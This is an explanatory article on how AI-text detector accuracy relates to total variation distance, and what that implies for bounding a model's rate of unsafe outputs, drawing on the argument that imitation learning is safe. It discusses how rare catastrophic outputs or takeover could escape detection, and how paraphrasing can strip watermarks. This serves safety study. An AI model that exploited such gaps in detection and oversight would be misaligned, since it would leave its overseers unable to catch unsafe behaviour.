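# Detector accuracy, total variation distance and the probability of unsafe AI outputs

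## Why compare an AI system's outputs with human outputs

An AI detector is any rule, applied by a program or a person, for guessing whether a human or an AI system produced an output. Teachers use detectors to check who wrote an essay, but detectors are also relevant to AI safety. If even the best possible detector does little better than guessing, the system must produce each kind of output about as often as people do, and one might hope that it is then about as unlikely as a person to do something catastrophic. The best detector's margin over guessing equals the total variation distance between the two sources, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is harder to determine what that distance implies about very rare outputs, mainly because even a small distance can be large compared with the probability of a rare output.

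### Distributions, events and detectors

A language model given the same prompt twice will often write two different answers, and so will a person. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, a study of models that imitate particular chat and forum users, point out that the set of plausible replies to a message is enormous. Comparing one human answer with one model answer therefore reveals little. It is more useful to compare probability distributions, which assign a probability to each possible answer. The probabilities change with the question, so each distribution is conditional on the prompt. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, write p_H(y | x) for the probability that people give answer y in context x. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a human lottery and an AI lottery over all possible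 texts. The reader sees only the resulting text and has to infer which lottery produced it. The human distribution is P_H and the model distribution is P_M, both for the same prompts.

An event is any set of outputs, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its members. If people answer a question with "yes" 60% of the time, "no" 30% and "unsure" 10%, the event "anything other than yes" has probability 0.4. The event that matters for safety is U, the set of unacceptable outputs, such as working instructions for a weapon or a command that wipes a hospital's records. P_H(U) is the probability that a human output is in U, and P_M(U) is the probability that a system output is. An output can also be a long course of action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) defines a bad event as a set of whole histories of actions and observations.

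Someone has to decide what counts as U. *Trial without Error* (2017), a paper on human supervision of learning systems, uses "catastrophic" only for actions that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. For example, a self-driving car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it may never hit a pedestrian. The safety argument needs a similarly strict definition of U, because the claim that people hardly ever do U would be false if U included ordinary mistakes.

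A detector's true-positive rate is the share of the model's outputs that it labels "AI", and its false-positive rate is the share of human outputs that it labels "AI". Its advantage is the first rate minus the second. A detector that labels 60% of the model's outputs and 59% of the human outputs "AI" has an advantage of 0.01. Accuracy, the share of all outputs that the detector labels correctly, also depends on what share of the outputs come from the model. If 99% of the outputs are human, a detector that always answers "human" is 99% accurate, but its advantage is zero. When half the outputs are human and half are the model's, advantage equals twice the accuracy minus one, so an advantage of 0.01 corresponds to an accuracy of 50.5%.

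### The argument from imitation

With these terms the hope has three steps:

1. A trusted human population, responding to these prompts, almost never produces an unsafe output: P_H(U) is tiny.
2. The system's outputs are close to that population's outputs: P_M is close to P_H.
3. So the system almost never produces an unsafe output: P_M(U) is tiny.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) make nearly this argument for the most extreme choice of U. They consider imitation learners, which are trained to predict what a human would do and output a sample from that prediction. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would then accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell from a person, but an advanced imitator will probably copy people well. Cohen and Hutter conclude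 that the target of imitation training, being indistinguishable from humans, is safe in itself. They contrast it with long-horizon reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for competence but not for resembling people.

Several other proposals share the idea. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues accept that imitation has many of the safety benefits of their own scheme, since an imitator also tries only to produce the outputs of safe humans. But they see no reason to expect a pure imitator to exceed the abilities of the people it copies. The AI company Conjecture proposed something related in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), aiming to build systems with predictable limits. In robotics, *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) considers factories where people work alongside industrial robots, which cannot learn by trial and error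 which movements injure someone. Human operators slow down when they sense danger, so a robot can learn signs of caution from them without ever seeing an accident. Cohen and colleagues come closest to a proof. They consider an imitator that hands control back to the human when its models of the human disagree, and they bound the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the human in charge.

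The argument depends on which human population the system is compared with. Schnell denies that there is one natural distribution of human writing, since a schoolchild in an examination, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language produce text with different distributions. He cites a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native writers. The detectors flagged 61.3% of them on average. A narrow group of careful professionals has a lower P_H(U) than the general public, but the outputs of a model that learned from everybody's text will probably be further from that group's writing. Both the distance and P_H(U) must refer to the same population, so evidence that the system resembles internet users in general cannot be combined with evidence that surgeons are careful.

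The human record also shows only what people did with the means they had, and nobody has ever had the means to control all of humanity. We don't know how often people would take such control if they could, and a very capable imitator might face prompts that give it the means to. Cohen and Hutter's historical premise is true, but it supports a low P_H(U) only for situations like the ones people have been in.

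Critics of imitation have mostly disputed the claim that the imitator will be close to the human. *Trial without Error* accepts that copying humans gives a much safer starting point than random behaviour, but warns that any deviation between the human and the learned policy can lead to an unsafe action. David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) warns that, because human decisions come out of planning, a good imitator will probably learn to plan, and may learn a planning process that differs from the human one in dangerous ways. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct this argument, "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so a learner that prefers simple explanations may settle on the first. They reply that human planning is lazy and bounded, that the training data are full of evidence of this, and that a system capable of taking over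 the world should be able to notice the difference.

That reply is strong when a system always plans in an inhuman way, but weaker when it lapses only rarely. An unsafe output may be easy to recognise once it appears, but a system that produces one in every hundred attempts is still hard to tell from a person on the other ninety-nine. Cohen and Hutter's phrase "easily distinguishable" fits the catastrophic act itself, whereas the safety argument only works if the system is easily distinguishable before the act occurs.

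### Three things "humanlike" can mean

People call an AI system humanlike when it uses similar wording to humans, makes similar decisions, or produces every event with nearly the same probability as humans do. Evidence for one of these similarities is weak evidence for the others.

A model can say what a person would say without sounding like that person, even in ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model to reply as a particular person would, given samples of that person's earlier messages. An AI judge scored how well the replies passed for that person's. A version rewarded for covering the same points as the person's real reply did not score significantly better than the version it was trained from. A version rewarded for fooling a judge passed more often and covered the content equally well. GPT-5, with no special training for the task, covered much of what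 real Reddit users had said, but its long, hedged prose hurt its score for passing as human. When human judges tried to pick the real person's reply out of a pair, they chose the imitation from the version trained to fool a judge 57% of the time on chat messages and 50% on Reddit comments. Each of these results rests on about a hundred replies, which is enough to judge how a model usually writes but far too few to reveal behavior that occurs once in a million replies.

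A model can evidently pass for a person in conversation without being a good guide to what people choose in an experiment. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) cites controlled Turing tests in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, and cautions that similar outputs can come from very different underlying processes. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models with people on Psych-201, a large collection of transcripts from behavioural experiments. It found that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, consistently made models worse matches for human behaviour, and that the gap was wider in newer generations. However, the two papers did not put the same models through both tests.

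Yuan and colleagues offer an explanation for part of this drift. People may want an assistant to be patient and thorough while their own answers to the same question are short and incomplete. When training gives extra weight to the answers people prefer, its target moves away from the distribution of answers people give, unless they like all those answers equally. They tested this on two models, using only answers written by humans and voted on by other humans. The stronger the weighting, the less probability the trained models gave to human answers they had not seen. Weighting the unpopular answers had the same effect, so the loss does not come from a defect in people's preferences.

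This limits how far the argument applies to today's assistants. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all the leading language models are reinforcement learners that their designers keep close to a purely predictive base model. These models are not the pure imitators that Cohen and Hutter defend, and anyone relying on their closeness to a human population would first have to measure it.

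The safety argument requires the strictest of the three meanings, closeness on every event. U contributes almost nothing to a system's average style or typical choices, so a comparison of averages can miss it completely. Closeness on every event covers U even if nobody has listed its members. Total variation distance measures this kind of closeness. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outputs in common.

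### Additive and multiplicative guarantees

Two probabilities can be close because their difference is small or because their ratio is near one. An additive guarantee limits the difference:

P_M(U) ≤ P_H(U) + δ

A multiplicative guarantee limits the ratio:

P_M(U) ≤ C × P_H(U)

Here δ (delta) and C are fixed numbers established for the system. The table compares δ = 0.01 with C = 2 for events that humans produce at different rates.

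| Human probability of the event | Most that δ = 0.01 permits | Most that C = 2 permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) | 0.010000001 | 0.000000002 |

For a common event, the additive guarantee is much tighter than the multiplicative one. The two set the same ceiling when the human probability is one in a hundred. Below that, the additive ceiling hardly changes because δ is larger than the human probability, while the multiplicative ceiling falls in proportion to the human probability. If humans never produce an event, the system can't produce it under a multiplicative guarantee with any finite C, but it can still produce it up to one time in a hundred under an additive guarantee.

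How much an increase in a rare event's probability matters depends on the event. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda argue that a rise from 1% to 2% should worry us much less than a rise from 10⁻⁹ to 1%. Both are increases of about one percentage point, so an additive guarantee does not distinguish between them. They reason that people already keep devastating events below a 1% chance. If people keep an event's probability down to one in a billion, they may have very good reasons to avoid it, and there is no obvious limit to how bad it could be. Some events, like a particular odd sentence, are rare only because nobody cares about them, and making them much more frequent does no harm. But U contains only unacceptable outputs, so for U the ratio of the probabilities is usually the quantity to watch.

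Suppose that humans in the trusted population produce one unsafe output per billion, so P_H(U) = 10⁻⁹, and that the total variation distance between the system and those humans is 0.01. Even the best possible detector would then be right only 50.5% of the time on an equal mix of human and system outputs, and most people would call the system indistinguishable from a human. In a billion outputs, a multiplicative guarantee with C = 2 would allow the system at most two unsafe ones on average, while an additive guarantee with δ = 0.01 would allow about ten million.

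## Why the best possible detector measures total variation distance

Every detector labels some set of outputs "AI". Its true-positive rate is the probability that the model's output falls in that set, and its false-positive rate is the probability that a human's output does. The detector's advantage is the difference between these two rates, which for any set cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the model and human distributions.

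An example with four possible outputs is small enough to check by hand. Suppose a server's disk is full and someone asks what to do. The possible answers are to delete the temporary files, compress the old logs, ask the owner which files matter, or wipe the whole disk. Only wiping the disk is unsafe, so U contains only that answer. The table gives the probability of each answer from human administrators and from two AI models.

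| Answer | Human | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the temporary files | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Compress the old logs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Ask the owner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wipe the disk (unsafe) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

### Three ways to write the distance

The definition as the largest event gap is:

TV = the maximum, over all events A, of |P_M(A) − P_H(A)|

Model 1 wipes the disk with probability 0.1, and humans never do. Model 2 compresses the logs with probability 0.4, and humans do so with probability 0.3. For each model, no other event has a larger gap between the model's probability and the humans', so both models are at a total variation distance of 0.1 from the humans.

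Checking every event soon becomes impossible, because four outputs form 16 different events and thirty outputs form more than a billion. Two other formulas give the same number after one pass through the outputs. In both, Σ means "add up over all outputs x":

TV = ½ Σ |P_M(x) − P_H(x)|

TV = 1 − Σ min(P_M(x), P_H(x))

For Model 1, the absolute differences are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1, and half their sum is 0.1. The smaller probabilities in the four rows are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. They add up to 0.9, which is the overlap between the two distributions, and one minus the overlap is again 0.1.

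A short proof shows that the formulas agree. The difference P_M(A) − P_H(A) is largest when A contains every output that the model produces more often than humans do and none that it produces less often. Let G be this largest difference. Both distributions add up to one, so on the outputs outside A the model's total probability is lower than the human total by G. An event that is more likely under the human distribution therefore can't have a gap wider than G either, which makes G the largest event gap. The absolute differences add up to 2G, so half their sum is G. The smaller of the two probabilities of an output is the model's probability minus any excess over the human one. Over all outputs, the model's probabilities add up to one and the excesses add up to G, so the overlap is 1 − G.

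In lecture notes on Markov chains, Shantanam (2010) illustrates part of this with two curves that each enclose an area of one. The total area between the curves where the first is higher must equal the total area where the second is higher, and that area is the total variation distance.

### The optimal detector

Schnell gives an imaginary detector every advantage: it knows both distributions exactly, and half of the outputs it reads come from each source. The probability that an output is x and came from the model is then ½ P_M(x), and the probability that it is x and came from a human is ½ P_H(x). The best guess is whichever source gives x the higher probability, and ties don't matter. The guess is wrong whenever the less likely source produced x, which happens with probability ½ min(P_M(x), P_H(x)). Adding this up over all outputs gives half the overlap:

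lowest possible error = ½ (1 − TV)

highest possible accuracy = ½ + TV/2

Advantage is twice the accuracy minus one, so the highest possible advantage is exactly TV. A better algorithm can come closer to this limit but can't pass it, because where the distributions overlap, the output doesn't contain enough information to determine which distribution it came from. Random guessing doesn't raise the limit either, because a detector that sometimes guesses at random is a mixture of fixed rules, and a mixture can't be more accurate than the best rule in it.

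Statisticians know the result as Le Cam's lemma. In the version given by Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, a detector's false-positive rate plus its false-negative rate (the share of model outputs it misses) is always at least 1 − TV. The likelihood-ratio detector, which labels x as AI whenever P_M(x) is at least as large as P_H(x), reaches that minimum.

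In the disk example, an optimal detector for Model 1 labels an answer "AI" if it advises wiping the disk and "human" otherwise. It catches 10% of the model's answers and never mislabels a human one, so its accuracy on an equal mix is the average of 10% and 100%, or 55%. An optimal detector for Model 2 labels an answer "AI" if it advises compressing the logs and "human" otherwise. It catches 40% of the model's answers and correctly labels 70% of the human ones, which also averages 55%. The two models have the same TV distance from the human distribution and the same best detector accuracy, yet Model 1 destroys the server's data one time in ten and Model 2 never does. TV measures how much probability has shifted away from the human distribution, regardless of whether it went to harmless or disastrous answers.

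Someone who looked at the outputs the detector flags would see the difference at once, provided the detector reads enough of each output. *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models* (Helm, Priebe and Yang, 2023) points out that many detectors first transform the text into something simpler, such as a single score, and that no transformation can improve on the optimal classifier for the original text. Some transformations make detection much worse. For example, a detector might record only whether an answer removes files, compresses them or asks a question. Humans remove files with probability 0.5. Model 1 removes temporary files with probability 0.4 and wipes the whole disk with probability 0.1, but the detector puts both in the same category, so the total is also 0.5. The probabilities of the other two categories match as well, so this detector has an advantage of zero.

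### When one source is more common

The share of outputs that come from the model does not affect the true-positive rate or the false-positive rate, because each rate is measured on outputs from only one source. The highest possible advantage is therefore TV whatever the share. However, the most accurate rule does depend on the share. If a fraction π of the outputs come from the model, the most accurate rule labels output x "AI" only when π × P_M(x) is larger than (1 − π) × P_H(x). When one output in a hundred comes from the model, this means the model must be more than 99 times as likely as a human to produce x.

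No human would wipe the disk, so that action meets this standard for Model 1, and the best accuracy is 99.1%. Model 2 is only a third more likely than a human to compress the logs, so the most accurate rule is to answer "human" every time, which is right 99% of the time. The two models have the same total variation distance, but their best accuracies differ when the mix is uneven. The distance can be calculated from the best accuracy alone only when the sources are equally common.

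The probability that an individual "AI" label is correct changes even more with the share of essays that are AI-written. Schnell imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human ones, an advantage of 0.9. If half of all essays are AI-written, 95% of the flagged essays are too. If only 1% are AI-written, the detector flags about 95 AI-written essays and 495 human ones out of every 10,000, so a flag is right about 16% of the time. An output is certain to have come from an AI only if no human could have produced it, which in the disk example is true only of the order to wipe the disk.

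Helm and colleagues propose a score that accounts for the mix of human and machine text. The score is one minus the ratio of the classifier's error to the error of a guesser who ignores the text and answers "machine" at random, as often as machine outputs occur. If the mix is equal and both kinds of mistake count equally, the guesser is wrong half the time, and the optimal classifier's score equals TV. The score is harder to interpret when the mix is very uneven. With 1% machine outputs, the guesser is wrong 1.98% of the time, while a rule that always answers "human" is wrong 1% of the time, so that rule scores almost 0.5 without detecting anything. To learn about the distance, it is better to test on an equal mix or report the true-positive and false-positive rates separately.

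### The area under the ROC curve

Many detectors give each text a numerical score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more of the model's outputs but also mislabels more human-written texts. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. It starts at (0, 0), where the detector labels nothing "AI", and ends at (1, 1), where it labels everything "AI". The area under the curve, or AUROC, is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen model output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human output, with ties counting as half.

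Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a ceiling on this area from TV. At every threshold the true-positive rate is at most the false-positive rate plus TV, and it can't exceed one. The curve therefore stays on or below a line that runs parallel to the diagonal, at a height TV above it, until the line reaches the top of the square. The part of the square above that line is a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting it from the whole square gives the bound:

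AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

Solving for TV turns a detector's score into a minimum distance:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 − 2 × AUROC)

If a detector reaches an AUROC of 0.9, TV is at least 1 − √0.2, or about 0.55. Apart from sampling error, this holds whether or not a better detector exists. Conversely, if TV is 0.01, the highest AUROC any detector can reach is just below 0.51.

A detector's performance at a single threshold is sometimes more informative than the area under its ROC curve. Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that a plagiarism detector should catch more than 90% of AI-written texts while accusing fewer than 1% of human authors. These rates differ by more than 0.89, so such a detector is possible only if TV is above 0.89.

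The likelihood-ratio detector always reaches the highest possible advantage, but it can fall short of the AUROC ceiling, because advantage depends on one point of the ROC curve and AUROC depends on all of it. Chakraborty and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the detector reaches the ceiling for any pair of distributions. In the disk example, TV is 0.1, so the ceiling is 0.595. Ranking the answers by the ratio P_M(x)/P_H(x) gives the best possible curve. For Model 1, this curve runs from (0, 0) to (0, 0.1), then to (0.5, 0.6) and (1, 1), and the area under it is 0.575. For Model 2, the area is 0.56.

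The best detector reaches the ceiling only if the model gives a total probability of TV to outputs that humans never produce, humans give the same total to outputs that the model never produces, and the two give every other output the same probability. Sadasivan and colleagues construct such a model to prove that no tighter general ceiling exists.

The optimal detector's AUROC is also at least ½ + TV/2, because its ROC curve passes through a point at height TV above the diagonal and never dips below the straight lines from that point to the ends of the diagonal. If the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.9, then TV lies between 0.55 and 0.8. For any other detector with that AUROC, only the lower limit on TV holds, since a better detector may score higher.

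### Why the distance covers unsafe events

The definition of TV as the largest event gap applies to the unsafe event as it does to every other:

|P_M(U) − P_H(U)| ≤ TV

The set U defines a detector that labels an output "AI" if it is unsafe and "human" otherwise. Its true-positive rate is P_M(U) and its false-positive rate is P_H(U), so its advantage is P_M(U) − P_H(U). This detector would be good if the model were much more likely than humans to produce unsafe outputs, and the opposite rule would be good if the model were much less likely to. No detector has an advantage greater than TV, so P_M(U) and P_H(U) differ by at most TV.

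For Model 1, checking whether an answer wipes the disk is an optimal detector, so the gap of 0.1 on U equals the TV distance. For Model 2, the gap on U is zero, although TV is still 0.1. An evaluator who knows only that TV is 0.1 and that humans never wipe the disk cannot tell which of the two models is under test, and can conclude only that the chance of a wiped disk is at most 0.1. TV is therefore the δ in an additive guarantee.

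Sadasivan and colleagues apply the same inequality to watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a developer hides in a model's choice of words so that a program can later recognise the text. Suppose someone runs watermarked text through a paraphrasing program whose rewordings are close in TV to those of human writers. The chance that the program's output carries the watermark can exceed the chance that a human rewording carries it by at most the TV between the two kinds of rewording. So either the program usually removes the watermark, or the watermark test often flags human rewordings. The argument applies to any watermark, including one whose pattern is secret.

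Technically, a real model's output may not be random, because language models usually pick their words with a pseudorandom number generator, which expands a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Sadasivan and colleagues report an argument by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues that the model's true distribution is therefore very far from the human one, since a person is extraordinarily unlikely to write exactly a text that the generator leads to. TV would then be close to one, and the bounds would be uninformative.

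They reply that a detector would need an infeasible amount of computation to exploit this unless it knew the seed. They therefore define a computational version of TV that counts only events that an efficient program can recognise. With a good generator, this version is at most negligibly larger than the TV that the model would have with truly random choices. The event inequality still holds in the same form for a real system, as long as an efficient program could tell whether an output belongs to U.

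## What the score of a real detector establishes

Nobody knows how likely a person or a model is to write each possible text, so nobody can build the optimal detector for real text. Evaluators have to use the detectors that exist. No detector's advantage exceeds TV, so a real detector's true advantage is a lower bound on TV. The argument from imitation needs an upper bound, because it claims that the distance is at most some small δ. A detector's success can therefore prove that a model is far from the human distribution, but its failure does not prove that the model is close. For example, a program that labels texts by flipping a coin has an advantage of zero even when the two sources have no text in common.

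*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared several detectors on the same texts and found that one can fail even when another easily tells AI text from human text. RoBERTa, an open-source detector trained on output from the much older GPT-2, labelled 99.4% of the passages by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as AI, but also 95.0% of the human passages. Its advantage was 0.044, and someone with no other detector might have concluded that the two kinds of text were almost indistinguishable. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 97.8% of the same Claude passages and none of the human ones, so the total variation distance was about 0.98 or more.

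### Where real detectors lose accuracy

In *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) work out exactly how far a detector's advantage falls short of TV:

TV = advantage + 2 × (detector's error − lowest possible error)

Both errors are for an equal mix of human and model texts. An evaluator can measure the advantage but not the term in brackets, because the lowest possible error depends on TV, which the evaluator is trying to estimate. To turn a low score into an upper bound on TV, the evaluator needs an independent reason to believe the detector is nearly optimal.

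A detector may be far from optimal because it never sees the features that differ. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) write in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* that the score of such a detector "can detect when a model is poor but cannot certify that it is good". In a variant of one of their examples, people choose equally often among 1,000 sentences, while a model always produces the same one. The total variation distance between the two is 0.999. Yet a judge who reads one sentence at a time and knows how people write, but not how the model does, sees an ordinary human sentence every time and can only guess whether a person or the model produced it.

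A detector that learns from examples is also limited to the differences those examples contain. Suppose a model produces a strange kind of answer once in a million outputs. A training set of 100,000 of its outputs has about a 90% chance of containing no such answer. The detector then can't learn to recognize that kind of answer, so somebody would have to anticipate it and add a rule.

A detector with the right text and training may still not do enough computation to use them. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked general-purpose language models to judge separately who wrote a text and who had the ideas in it. When they also asked for a list of observations with supporting quotations, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol became over ten percentage points better at recognising human ideas behind AI-written prose. Under standard cryptographic assumptions,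 there is also harmful content that no efficient inspector can recognise.

Trying many detectors helps but does not remove the problem. Tao and colleagues suggest that if no classifier gives a large lower bound, one can consider the two sources similar. That is a sensible working assumption for ranking image generators, which is how they use their method, but it is a weak safety guarantee because a better detector may appear later. Desai and colleagues tested two models on the same sample of 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, judged the authorship of the prose correctly 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, was right 94% of the time. Their averages give human and AI prose equal weight, so these accuracies correspond to advantages of about 0.10 and 0.89.

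### How many outputs a measurement takes

An evaluator sees a finite number of outputs, so even the detector's own advantage is an estimate. Suppose that the evaluator tests n outputs, half from each source, and that the detector is right about half the time. The standard error of its accuracy is then √(0.25/n). Advantage is twice the accuracy minus one, so its standard error is twice as large, or 1/√n. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

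margin = 1.96/√n

For a margin of 0.01, n has to be (1.96/0.01)², or about 38,400 outputs. The number grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of 0.1 takes 384 outputs and a margin of 0.001 takes 3.8 million. An evaluator would need almost four billion billion outputs to measure an advantage to within 10⁻⁹, the rate at which humans produce the unsafe event in the running example.

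These figures are for a detector that labels about half of all outputs "AI", which is the least favourable case. If it labels only about 1% of the outputs from each source "AI", about 1,500 outputs are enough for a margin of 0.01. The formula also assumes that the outputs are independent. Ten passages by one author provide less information than ten passages by different authors, so a test that reuses authors needs more passages.

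If a detector has a measured advantage of zero on 38,400 outputs, the evaluator can be fairly confident that its true advantage is below 0.01. But this bound applies only to that detector. Collecting more outputs narrows the confidence interval around the detector's advantage but doesn't bring the advantage closer to TV.

A lower bound also requires measuring the advantage on texts the evaluator did not use to choose the detector or threshold. If the evaluator tries several detectors or thresholds on one set of texts and reports the largest advantage found there, some of that advantage may be luck.

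### HUSE, an early attempt to estimate the optimal error

In 2019, Hashimoto and colleagues tried to approximate the optimal detector. They considered classifiers that learn directly from text too unreliable to replace human judges. Their method, HUSE, estimates twice the lowest possible error, which equals the overlap between the distributions of model and human text. It relies on the fact that an optimal detector needs only the probability that the model produces a given text and the probability that humans do.

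A computer can calculate the first number for any model that outputs its probabilities, but it can't calculate the second, so Hashimoto and colleagues asked 20 online workers how typical each sentence was and averaged their ratings. They checked this substitute on sentences from Reddit, where the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often people had written the sentence. They then plotted each sentence by its typicality and the model's log probability per word. A simple classifier labelled each sentence as human or machine according to the majority of the 15 nearest other points. HUSE is twice this classifier's error rate.

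They applied the method to headlines summarising news stories, replies in Reddit conversations, last sentences of short stories, and sentences written without a prompt. For some tasks they also lowered the temperature, which makes the model favour its most probable words. For stories they also tried a system that retrieved a sentence from the training data. The table converts their scores into estimates of TV by subtracting each from one. The first estimate uses the workers' ratings alone, and the second adds the model's probabilities.

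| Task | Ratings alone | Ratings and model probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Headlines, normal temperature | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Headlines, low temperature | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| Conversation, normal temperature | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Conversation, low temperature | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Story endings, normal temperature | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Story endings, retrieved from training data | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Sentences without a prompt | 0.12 | 0.14 |

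Lowering the temperature moved the model further from the human distribution, even though it made the headlines almost indistinguishable from real ones to human judges. The model stopped producing clumsy headlines, but it also stopped producing many headlines that journalists do write. Readers who see one headline at a time can't notice that these are missing. For example, when the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, dismissed their president, a newspaper wrote that the team had shaken up its "front office". The workers found this headline exactly as typical as the model's own, but the model gave it a far lower probability than its own headlines, so a classifier with access to that probability could recognise it as human.

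HUSE still gives only a lower bound on TV, because typicality ratings are an imperfect substitute for human probabilities and the classifier is not optimal. The samples were also small: 100 human and 100 model sentences per task. Hashimoto and colleagues report that their estimates were stable with 50 test sentences, but by the formula above, 200 independent sentences give a margin of about 0.14 near chance accuracy. That margin is small enough to distinguish 0.08 from 0.74, but it is as large as the estimate for the sentences without a prompt.

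### When a detector's advantage converges to the distance

In some cases, a detector provably approaches the optimum. Tao and colleagues study two sources whose outputs are lists of numbers that follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves). The optimal rule for telling two such sources apart is always a quadratic function of those numbers, so Tao and colleagues train a classifier that can represent every such function. As the number of samples grows, its error approaches the lowest possible error and its advantage approaches TV.

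They also bound how quickly this happens. With n samples from each source and d terms in the quadratic formula, the average shortfall is at most a constant times

(d log n / n)^((γ+1)/(γ+2))

γ comes from a low-noise condition, which limits how often an output falls where both sources are almost equally likely. A larger γ means fewer ambiguous outputs and faster convergence. For two bell curves of equal width centred at µ and −µ, γ is 1 and the exponent is 2/3, but the bound also contains the factor µ^(−1/3), which grows as the curves move together. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the sources are nearly identical, which is the case the safety argument depends on.

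In simulations with between 2 and 12 numbers per output, the method of Tao and colleagues had an average error of 0.002 or 0.003. The error of a standard method, which first estimates the two densities, rose from 0.008 to 0.202 over the same range. Tao and colleagues extend their approach to other families of distributions for which the form of the optimal rule is also known, including the exponential, gamma and beta. Without such knowledge, estimates of TV for high-dimensional data can converge very slowly, according to theoretical work cited by Hashimoto and colleagues.

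Nobody has a formula like this for human or machine writing. Tao and colleagues point to evidence that embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents a text or image, are roughly Gaussian. If this were exactly true, their method could estimate the distance between two sets of embeddings. But an embedding can leave out some of a text's information, so even a perfect estimate for the embeddings would be only a lower bound on the distance between the texts. An approximate fit is also weak evidence about outputs that occur once in a billion times, since almost all the data used to check the fit come from common outputs.

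### What current detectors establish

Detectors have improved so much since 2019 that their lower bounds are now often close to one. Jabarian and Imas, two economists with no financial ties to the detectors' makers, used 1,992 human passages from before 2020. The passages came from news articles, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews, and their average length ranged from about 80 words for product reviews to 967 for novels. For each passage, they had four models write a counterpart with similar content and length.

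In 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested detectors on text from the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. The models wrote some passages from a prompt of a few words and others after reading five passages by an author whose style they had to imitate.

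Desai and colleagues used the largest collection, 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, averaging 751 words each. The documents include peer reviews, student essays, news, fiction and web pages. The study is less independent because one author works for the company that makes Pangram.

The table gives the measured advantages. The rows for Jabarian and Imas use a fixed threshold of 0.5 and the texts by Claude Opus 4. The rows for Desai and colleagues leave out human texts that an AI had edited.

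| Evaluation | Detector | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | TV is at least (before sampling error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 97.8% | 0.0% | 0.978 |
| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 97.1% | 0.7% | 0.964 |
| Jabarian and Imas | OriginalityAI | 62.7% | 0.1% | 0.626 |
| Epoch AI, basic prompts | Pangram | 100% | 0.0% | 1.000 |
| Epoch AI, style imitation | Pangram | 89.9% | 0.0% | 0.899 |
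| Epoch AI, style imitation | GPTZero | 89.2% | 0.0% | 0.892 |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0.00% | 0.967 |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% | 0.973 |
| Desai and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.10% | 0.985 |

A perfect score on a finite sample does not prove that TV is exactly one. When a detector makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. Pangram made no mistakes on Epoch AI's 495 human passages and 297 basic model passages, so its true error rates could be as high as 0.6% and 1%, which gives a lower bound on TV of about 0.98. Desai and colleagues' false-positive rates cover 9,687 English human texts, while their true-positive rates also cover other languages. Counting all the human texts would reduce each bound by less than 0.01.

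OriginalityAI's low figure is mostly due to the threshold. On novels, which make up half the corpus, its scores for human and Claude Opus 4 passages had an AUROC of 0.9999. This implies a TV of at least 0.986, by the formula in the previous section.

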